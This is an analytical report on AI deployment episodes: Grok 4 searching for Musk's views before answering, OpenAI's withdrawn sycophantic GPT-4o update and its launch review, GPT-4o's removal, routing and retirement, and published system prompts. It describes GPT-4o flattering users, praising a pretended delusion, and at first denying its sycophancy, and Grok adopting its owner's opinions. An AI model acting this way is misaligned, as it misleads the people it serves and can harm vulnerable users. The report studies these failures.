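Within two days of Grok 4's release, users discovered that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch found that Grok did the same on other controversial subjects.

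Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced Grok's searches for Musk's views at the first attempt by asking which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanding a one-word answer. In its visible reasoning, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and noted that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

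Willison found no instruction to consult Musk. Grok 4 readily printed its system prompt and the description of its search tool, and neither mentioned him. The prompt told the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) claims instead that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. But the article doesn't quote the instruction, and it wrongly states that xAI blamed a rogue employee for the Hitler posts, so it is weak evidence against the text that Willison obtained.

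Willison guessed that the model used Musk's opinions as a guide to its own because it could identify itself as Grok 4, built by xAI, and Musk as xAI's owner. This fits the effect of changing the question from "who do you support" to "who should one support", which no longer asks for Grok's opinion. On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI had an interest in an innocent explanation, but Willison had reached this one independently four days earlier.

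If this is right, Musk could influence Grok's answers on a controversial subject just by posting about it. Nobody at xAI had to edit anything, so people reviewing prompt changes would have had nothing to examine.

xAI used the prompt to suppress the habit. By July 13 it had added a comment saying that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI", and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later it added a rule that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The same prompt still allowed "politically incorrect" claims, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* noted.

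A related rule, which Willison (2025) copied from GitHub, told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity or preferences, and to avoid searching for them. The rule dealt with a problem in Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, which had been giving its surname as "Hitler", as The Verge reported in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. xAI said the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found jokes about the July 8 posts.

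Both rules are instructions not to look elsewhere when a user asks about Grok itself, so they interrupt the process at the same point. They don't change the weights, so Grok's tendency to treat the owner's views as its own remains.

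## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a newly trained version of GPT-4o, then the default model. It flattered people and agreed with almost anything they told it, a fault that AI researchers call sycophancy. Within five days the company had begun to withdraw it. The fault was mostly in the model's weights. No one at OpenAI is known to have written an instruction to flatter users, whereas critics of Grok could point to particular sentences in its prompt. The new version of GPT-4o had gone through several kinds of internal checks before release.

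### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched user feedback and its own measurements over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reprints an April 29 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, "hopefully later today".

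About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most of the people who opened it during those few days would have received the new version without choosing it. In examples collected by VentureBeat (2025), ChatGPT told one user that a joke business selling excrement on a stick was genius, and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, it praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

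OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But Altman posted on X that Friday that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality", and the release notes, which BGR reprinted the following Monday, mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Neither mentioned that OpenAI had started training the model on users' ratings or that some of the company's own testers had doubts. When BGR's writer asked ChatGPT whether it had become sycophantic, it at first denied it.

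### How approval came to outweigh frankness

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combine them into one model. The candidates for April included better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

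Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Each answer's total is the sum of its weighted scores, as in the earlier business-plan example. At first only the primary signal counts, with a weight of 1. One team then adds user ratings with a weight of 0.4, and another makes a change that reduces the primary signal's weight to 0.6.

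| Change | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | Frank |
| Ratings added | 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96 | 0.50 + 0.36 = 0.86 | Frank |
| Primary signal reduced | 0.48 | 0.30 | Frank |
| Both | 0.48 + 0.16 = 0.64 | 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 | Flattering |

With these scores, the flattering answer wins once ratings have more than three-fifths of the weight of the primary signal. Neither change reaches that point alone, but together they bring the ratio to two-thirds. Teams testing the changes separately would see the frank answer win each time, though by less than before. To find the problem, someone would have to test the combined model for flattery. Training repeats the comparison across a huge number of conversations, so a consistent lead of just 0.02 can teach the model to flatter habitually.

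OpenAI called its explanation of the update's sycophancy an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), supports the main point of that explanation. It reported that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

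The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an X post in which Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the system prompt used at launch had caused "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer account does not list this among the causes. If the prompt had been the main problem, the Sunday night edit should have fixed most of it, and OpenAI would have had less reason to replace the weights the next day, though it could still have done so as a precaution. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behavior, called system prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully. OpenAI likewise wrote in the GPT-5 system card that prompts are easy to modify but have less effect than post-training.

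### The review before launch

OpenAI's automated tests use fixed sets of questions to measure skills such as math and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. The April version generally did well on them. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked for harm that a malicious user might cause and for bad answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. They were not designed to catch a model flattering an ordinary user about a business idea. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users, but this work was not part of the launch process, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

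The company also ran A/B tests, giving a new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. Of the several candidates tested this way, a version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

This result was no reason to think the model wasn't flattering users, because OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked and then tested whether users liked it. The training had produced a sycophantic model because users like flattery, and such a model would pass the test for the same reason. To catch the fault, OpenAI needed a check that did not depend on users' approval, and the only one it had was the judgment of its expert testers.

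Those testers talk to each new model in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that HH had felt off to the team. It did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and OpenAI says that staff had been talking about the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Both accounts may be true if no one turned the discussion into a formal objection. The difference matters for judging the review, because OpenAI describes testers with a vague feeling that was easy to dismiss, while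 the employees' account suggests that specialists had identified the fault and lost the argument.

OpenAI says it had to weigh good test results against the "subjective flags" of its expert testers. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account identifies who made the final decision.

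### The version that came back

OpenAI's review missed the model's flattery, but users noticed it within a weekend, partly because it was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". He expected sycophancy in later systems to be harder to detect.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG from late March, had also been criticized as sycophantic. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes a post in which Altman complained that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI told users that GG was "more balanced", which was true compared with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements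 in math, science and coding. A rollback also restores the old model's faults, including those the company had hoped to fix.

OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the restored model, and GPT-4o remained the default until August 2025. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT that year, three of whom died, and several families have sued. The count does not show that flattery caused these crises or which version each person was using. But the withdrawn update was in service for less than a week, so if flattery contributed, much of the harm probably came from versions that OpenAI did not withdraw.

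### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI's first post drew criticism for saying too little; Willison called it "relatively thin". On May 2 the company published a much fuller account with a list of commitments:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (the invention of facts) would become grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good.
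- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, improve its other tests and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- In some cases it would let interested users try a model in an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce changes to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and explain the known limitations of each update.

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy produced the clearest early result. In the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the new default model, where lower is better, on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic. In early trials, sycophantic answers fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. If the same grading method produced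 the published results, the model had been trained to score well on it, and an independent grader might have found a smaller improvement.

Later system cards contain no comparable figure. In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests of how the model responds to signs of mental illness and whether it encourages unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) includes both as part of the standard review before deployment, but it has no sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has none either, nor do the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's next default models, list no sycophancy test. The newer tests cover the most dangerous consequences of sycophancy, but a model could pass them and still call a bad business idea brilliant.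 OpenAI may be running a sycophancy test without publishing the results.

It is harder to tell whether bad behavior can now block a launch, because a company that holds a model back usually has no reason to announce it. The cards show that OpenAI launched several models despite worse results. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional dependence. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm, and OpenAI released it after trials with real users showed no increase in bad answers.

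Before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 as the new default for its Plus and Pro plans, OpenAI tested it in long simulated conversations about self-harm. In these tests, 9.9 percent of messages broke OpenAI's policies, three times the 3.3 percent for the June version of the model Sol replaced, though Sol still did better than the May version. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use would be far lower. OpenAI called the increase from June statistically significant but launched Sol anyway because online trials had shown no increase in undesirable answers. It said it would investigate why the tests and trials differed.

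This resembles the decision of April 2025, when OpenAI also had a warning from one kind of test and favorable results from users. The online evidence was better this time, because the company counted bad answers instead of asking whether people liked the model. But OpenAI had acknowledged in the GPT-5.1 card that such answers are so rare, and A/B tests so small, that the online results have wide error bars, so a trial that finds no increase can't rule one out. The launch did not clearly break OpenAI's promise, which was to treat behavior as a possible reason to block a release, not to reject every model with a worse score. It does suggest that the company will still let online results outweigh a warning.

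OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can widely use it as a coding agent. These checks are mainly meant to catch a capable model acting beyond its authority, rather than one telling users what they want to hear.

The opt-in alpha phase does not appear in OpenAI's model release notes through August 2026. For GPT-5.5, the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Selected partners can find many faults, but OpenAI had described a test for which interested users could volunteer. It had promised the phase only "in some cases", so this was the weakest commitment on the list.

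OpenAI's record on announcing changes is better. In August 2024 it introduced one GPT-4o update with the phrase "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it did not know how to describe the difference in the model's answers. After the rollback, it began reporting much smaller changes. Ten days after its May 2025 post, it disclosed an edit to GPT-4o's system instructions that made the model more likely to use the image tool when a user wanted a picture. In March 2026 it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe". It also announced an update that Altman described as "Not a huge change", as The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) reported.

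However, OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and did not announce the change for 25 days. Its model release page also omits changes to the default model on June 24 and August 6, 2026, though the company documented both elsewhere.

OpenAI has mostly not kept its promise to explain known limitations. It did in June 2025, when it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice brought lower audio quality and occasional sounds resembling advertisements. Its later notes on changes in tone list only improvements and features being removed. In the note of May 28, 2026, for example, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read and more natural. The note has no safety scores for that version, though the August system card does. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-6 in October, its release note covered who would get which model and the new interactive answers, but not any weaknesses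 in the models' behavior.

OpenAI's first post had also promised to give users more choice and the public more say. By late 2025 users could choose among several personalities, and that September the company revised its Model Spec, partly in response to public input. Outsiders have almost no way to check another promise, to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Commercial pressure remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 Turley told employees the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. By May 2026 more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to heise online's *OpenAI improves the ChatGPT that almost everyone uses*, so a similar mistake could now reach almost twice as many people.

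### Who was the author of the flattery?

Jang said that the sycophancy was unintentional, and the evidence supports this. OpenAI had discouraged it in its Model Spec, and the company had little to gain from a model that people mocked. But the sycophancy resulted from OpenAI's deliberate choices. The company chose to train on user ratings and decided how much they would count. It also picked HH from among several candidates and released it despite its testers' doubts.

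Users also played a part, because their ratings helped train the model. But each user was rating a single answer, and those who gave a thumbs-up to a compliment were not asking for a chatbot that compliments everyone. OpenAI used those ratings to shape the model's default personality for hundreds of millions of people.

A single employee could not easily have produced this update, unlike the Grok edits of February and May 2025 as xAI described them, but nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to the launch. Calling what happened "unintended" is a little generous, because OpenAI had been looking for a version that people would like and come back to, and HH did best on both measures.

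## The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app. Withdrawing a model means users of the same app get answers from a different one, even though the withdrawn model's weights and prompt haven't changed. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. In September it began sending some of their messages to other models, and in February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

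### August 2025: removal and return

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the August 7 release notes, which listed eight older models that OpenAI would retire. Existing GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. ChatGPT users lost the old models as soon as GPT-5 reached their accounts, but developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

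OpenAI wanted to simplify the app because its menu of models confused people, and many had stayed with GPT-4o just because it was the default. GPT-5 came with a router that would choose a model for them, but it broke on the first day. Altman wrote that this "autoswitcher" was out of service for "a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some of the first complaints were therefore about a faulty GPT-5.

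On August 8, Altman took questions about GPT-5 on Reddit, and complaints soon filled the thread. About a day after the removal, he replied that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". By August 12 it was back in the menu for all paying users, with GPT-5 still the default. Altman added, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Free users did not get it back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to customers leaving, and free users had no subscriptions to cancel.

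OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a later post that it had removed GPT-4o and then brought it back. It said some Plus and Pro subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

### September 2025: messages sent to another model

OpenAI announced the next change in advance. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, the company said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". According to the company's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

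The router switched models one message at a time. If someone chose GPT-4o and, an hour into the chat, wrote something the system classed as sensitive, another model would answer that message in the same window. GPT-4o would answer the next message unless that one also triggered a switch.

In late September, users worked out what was happening. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a partisan account by lex-au, one of the objectors, dates the discovery to September 27 and says that technical data from the app showed messages going to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley explained the system on X only after that, in the statement that Willison reprinted. He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics" and said the replacement might be a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations.

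The Decoder saw this as an expansion of a safeguard that OpenAI had presented as a response to acute distress. The September 2 post was vaguer, mentioning distress only as an example, but it had named only reasoning models as the destination. Neither statement explained how sensitive a message had to be, so outsiders could not tell how many ordinary conversations the router was redirecting.

OpenAI had told the public about the routing, but ChatGPT did not tell users when it happened unless they asked. Seven weeks earlier, Altman had promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query".

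Users could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. One user it quotes called the menu "a model picker that's now basically UI theater". On October 3, OpenAI changed the destination to GPT-5 Instant, but the routing still applied to anyone who had selected a non-reasoning model, including GPT-4o. The company later added a "Used GPT-5" label that sometimes appeared under a rerouted reply, according to an OpenAI description quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*.

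In December, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on its free plan and its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model for harder questions. OpenAI wrote that the change was "to maximize choice". Its note does not mention the routing of sensitive messages.

### February 2026: retirement

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Users had known since August 2025 that the model's future depended on usage, but 15 days is hard to describe as "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave several other models more notice, according to its release notes.

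| Model | Announced | Removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking | November 12, 2025 | February 13, 2026 | Three months |
| GPT-4o, retirement | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | May 28, 2026 | June 27, 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | May 28, 2026 | August 26, 2026 | 90 days |

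OpenAI gave some organizations more time with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that business and university customers could keep using it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. OpenAI moved everyone else's old conversations to newer models.

Only some versions of GPT-4o remained available through the API. OpenAI said that nothing there would change for the time being, but according to Wu it removed the alias for ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o on February 17. The newest dated snapshot was from November 2024, so people used to the 2025 versions could no longer get them anywhere. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the remaining versions are due to leave the API in January 2027.

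OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that newer models now had the qualities people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, 0.1 percent of which would be 700,000 people, though the daily number would be lower.

The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could use it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, describes a petition objecting that free users could not select the model and that paying users had to keep switching back to it by hand. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users had been on paid plans, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small minority, so the objection weakens OpenAI's argument from low usage but does not refute it.

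### The people who objected

Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent described an emotional bond with it. One user had named the model Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

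Lai also tested whether losing the choice of model turned grievances into demands for rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 percent contained the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 15 percent of other posts. But nearly all of the difference came from 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which contained such language. Posts that described the loss more mildly were no more likely to contain it than posts that didn't mention the loss at all. The two measures are also close in meaning, since complaining about being forced to switch is similar to demanding a choice. Lai treats the result as suggestive, and notes that the posts came from only 381 accounts.

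Wu's study is much larger. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Wu defined a set of categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into them. About 40 percent of the usable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent cited trust or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 percent users' rights, and 28 percent the lack of an equal replacement. A post could count toward two categories.

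In 46 percent of the posts with a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them. In 42 percent they wanted access to the model, and in about 1 percent they wanted compensation or another remedy. These figures are provisional. Wu compared one person's coding of reasons in a sample of 200 posts with the majority coding by five models and found moderate to good agreement, but has not yet run the same checks on the demands.

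Neither study can show how ChatGPT users in general felt, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to post under a protest hashtag. Some evidence suggests that the loss was milder than on apps built for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about the GPT-5 switch with posts about Replika, a companion app that removed erotic roleplay in 2023. Both changes caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health.

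### Safety, cost and consent

OpenAI's safety concerns involved the same emotional bond that many protesters wanted to protect. Shortly before launching GPT-5, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 publicly posted ChatGPT conversations, cited in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to people who seemed to believe them. One participant interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) described the August removal as a shock and named "how dependent I am emotionally on GPT" as a major concern.

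*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this view, passionate protest is a symptom of the problem and a poor reason to keep the model. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" was harsher in November 2025, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it "dies soon".

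This argument explains the retirement less well than the routing, because OpenAI did not give safety as a reason in its January post. The company said that retiring models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists the likely savings from running fewer models as support, testing, safety monitoring and computing capacity.

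The objectors' complaint about reliance applied to work as well as companionship. One creative professional in Lai's sample called losing GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". People had spent months learning how to get good results from the model, and GPT-5's better average score did not make up for that lost time. Their complaint about consent was sharpest over the routing, because subscribers had paid to choose their model and OpenAI then overrode that choice for individual messages.

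Safety can justify overriding that choice, at least for someone in acute distress, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't label the switch at first. A label could conceivably upset a distressed user, but OpenAI later added one, so it evidently didn't consider this a serious obstacle.

Safety is another reason to give users notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which warning people before ending an immersive AI interaction reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were most attached. Removal without warning was probably hardest on the users OpenAI was most worried about.

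### What the protest won

The August protest won paying users another six months with GPT-4o and probably helped establish transition periods. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.1 in November 2025, it kept GPT-5 available to paying users for three months so that they could switch at their own pace. OpenAI says feedback on GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to controls for traits such as warmth.

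The protesters neither won a way to opt out of the safety routing nor delayed the retirement, even though posting in Wu's data peaked around the retirement in February, above its August level. In August, OpenAI had upset a large share of its customers at once with a malfunctioning replacement, and it could placate them by restoring a menu option. By February, most of them had moved on, and those who remained mattered little to OpenAI commercially.

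User pressure also depends on people noticing a change and identifying it correctly. In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, 22 percent of discussions about models described a companion's personality drifting while the model version stayed the same. Some of these users may have detected an unannounced change, while others may have read too much into ordinary variation between answers.

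Since the retirement, the campaign has asked for less. On February 28, more than thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights or, failing that, to promise publicly not to delete them. By October 11, a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, while one asking OpenAI to release the weights for noncommercial research had 472. OpenAI had not responded to the campaign, according to 量子位, which contrasts this with Anthropic's promise in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists.

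In November 2026 OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 and was already rolling out its replacement, GPT-6.2. Users protested again. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) quotes one reaction, "this is painful", and reports that fans of the old model consider GPT-6.2 inferior.

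## Published system prompts: what xAI and Anthropic disclose

In most of the episodes so far, users noticed a change because the answers became strange. Publishing system prompts lets outsiders also catch changes that leave the answers looking normal. Anthropic has published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI has published Grok's since May 2025, when it responded to an unauthorized edit.

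The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on nine large AI companies, found that only Anthropic and xAI disclosed the system prompts of their deployed models as of June 3, 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai disclosed none. The previous edition, from winter 2025, covered eight companies and found that only the same two published their prompts. Publishing prompts does little to raise a company's grade. In information sharing, one of the six subjects the index grades, OpenAI received a B- without disclosing any prompts, while xAI received a D.

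### The two records

| | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where | A public repository on GitHub | A page for each model in the company's documentation |
| Products covered | Grok's website, the Grok bot and Explain feature on X, and text added to API requests | Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps |
| Form of the history | Individual changes, with added and removed lines marked | The full text of each version, under its date |
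| Known gaps | Some instructions in use in July 2025 | Tool instructions, versions used with web search, the wording of reminders |
| Latest known entry | December 2025, as of June 2026 | November 9, 2026 |

xAI's format is easier to read, because GitHub shows exactly which lines changed. Even a tiny edit stands out. Willison (2025) noticed that xAI later appended the words "even when asked" to its July 2025 rule against searching the web for Grok's identity or preferences. Presumably some users had been getting around the rule by telling Grok to search.

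But xAI seems to have stopped updating its record. The Future of Life Institute found that the company had last updated the repository in December 2025, at least five months before the index's cutoff. xAI had changed Grok's instructions at least four times in ten days in July 2025, so it probably kept changing them after December without posting the changes. In April, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products, in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. xAI's repository was still online then, but it had not been updated for about four months.

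It is unclear whether xAI has resumed since June. The repository was still public in August 2026, on a GitHub account now called SpaceXAI Org. SpaceXAI says there that it holds prompts for the Grok assistant and the bot on X, but the listing does not show the date of the latest change.

By June the institute had counted 25 entries for 13 Claude models, and Anthropic has since added three to the Opus 5 page. The company has become more candid about what it leaves out. In the late November wording of its introductory page, it acknowledges unpublished versions, which it did not mention in what appears to be an earlier wording.

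### Reading one edit line by line

Because Anthropic dates its published system prompts, outsiders can see how it changed Opus 5's voting rules. The October 30 version ends its section on political fairness with a rule about users' personal characteristics. Under this rule, a user's party or ideology is "context, not the answer", and Claude must not respond by "pointing users to the candidate, party or position associated with that characteristic".

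On November 9 Anthropic kept the first half of that rule and loosened the second, so that Claude must now not answer a voting question "from such a characteristic alone". Suppose a user says, "I'm a Republican and I want lower property taxes. Who should I vote for?" Claude could hardly have named the Republican candidate under the October wording without seeming to break the rule, but now it can if the candidate's position on property taxes supports the answer.

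Anthropic also added a 13-sentence paragraph that has no counterpart in the October version. In it, Anthropic first tells Claude to help "as fully as it can" and leave the final choice to the user. Anthropic then tells Claude to organize each race around the user's priorities and note which options the user's trusted groups and writers have backed. If the user hasn't mentioned any priorities, Claude should give a short, neutral rundown and then ask what matters most to them.

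The prompt then bars Claude from naming a party, even when the user asks which one fits, and from filling out a ballot, including by listing votes race by race. The last three sentences tell Claude not to open with what it won't do, to be kind if it has to refuse to fill out a ballot, and not to lecture.

Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) about photographing a ballot with dozens of local contests and asking Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude initially declined. Under the November rules, it still would not complete Taylor's ballot, but it should now begin with a summary and a question about Taylor's priorities.

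Election day was November 3, so people who consulted Opus 5 in the last days of the campaign did so under the stricter rule, if their chats used the published version. The instructions to help more fully came six days after the election. Anthropic did not change its long October paragraph on treating politicians and parties equally.

Anthropic publishes only the text of its system prompts, so the record doesn't show why it made these changes. The company may have been responding to complaints like Taylor's, to its own tests or to something else. The institute's definition of full transparency includes explaining how and why a company made its key design decisions.

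Anthropic may save up changes and publish them together, in which case a prompt's date shows when a batch came out, not when the company decided on each rule. The Opus 5 prompt of November 9 also has an updated list of models, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 that day, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The October 30 version introduced the first voting rules along with unrelated rules about children's medicine doses and mannered prose.

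The July 24 version of Opus 5's prompt lists Fable 5 as the newest Fable model, and Anthropic logged no newer version until October 30. But Willison was already using Fable 5.1 on September 2. Either the prompt's information about Anthropic's products was out of date for eight weeks, or Anthropic was using a version it hadn't logged.

### Guessing at motives

Readers can sometimes infer a motive from when a prompt changes. Willison found a long new ban on reproducing song lyrics in Fable 5.1's prompt. News had broken days earlier that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic over training on databases of song lyrics, and Willison doubted the timing was a coincidence.

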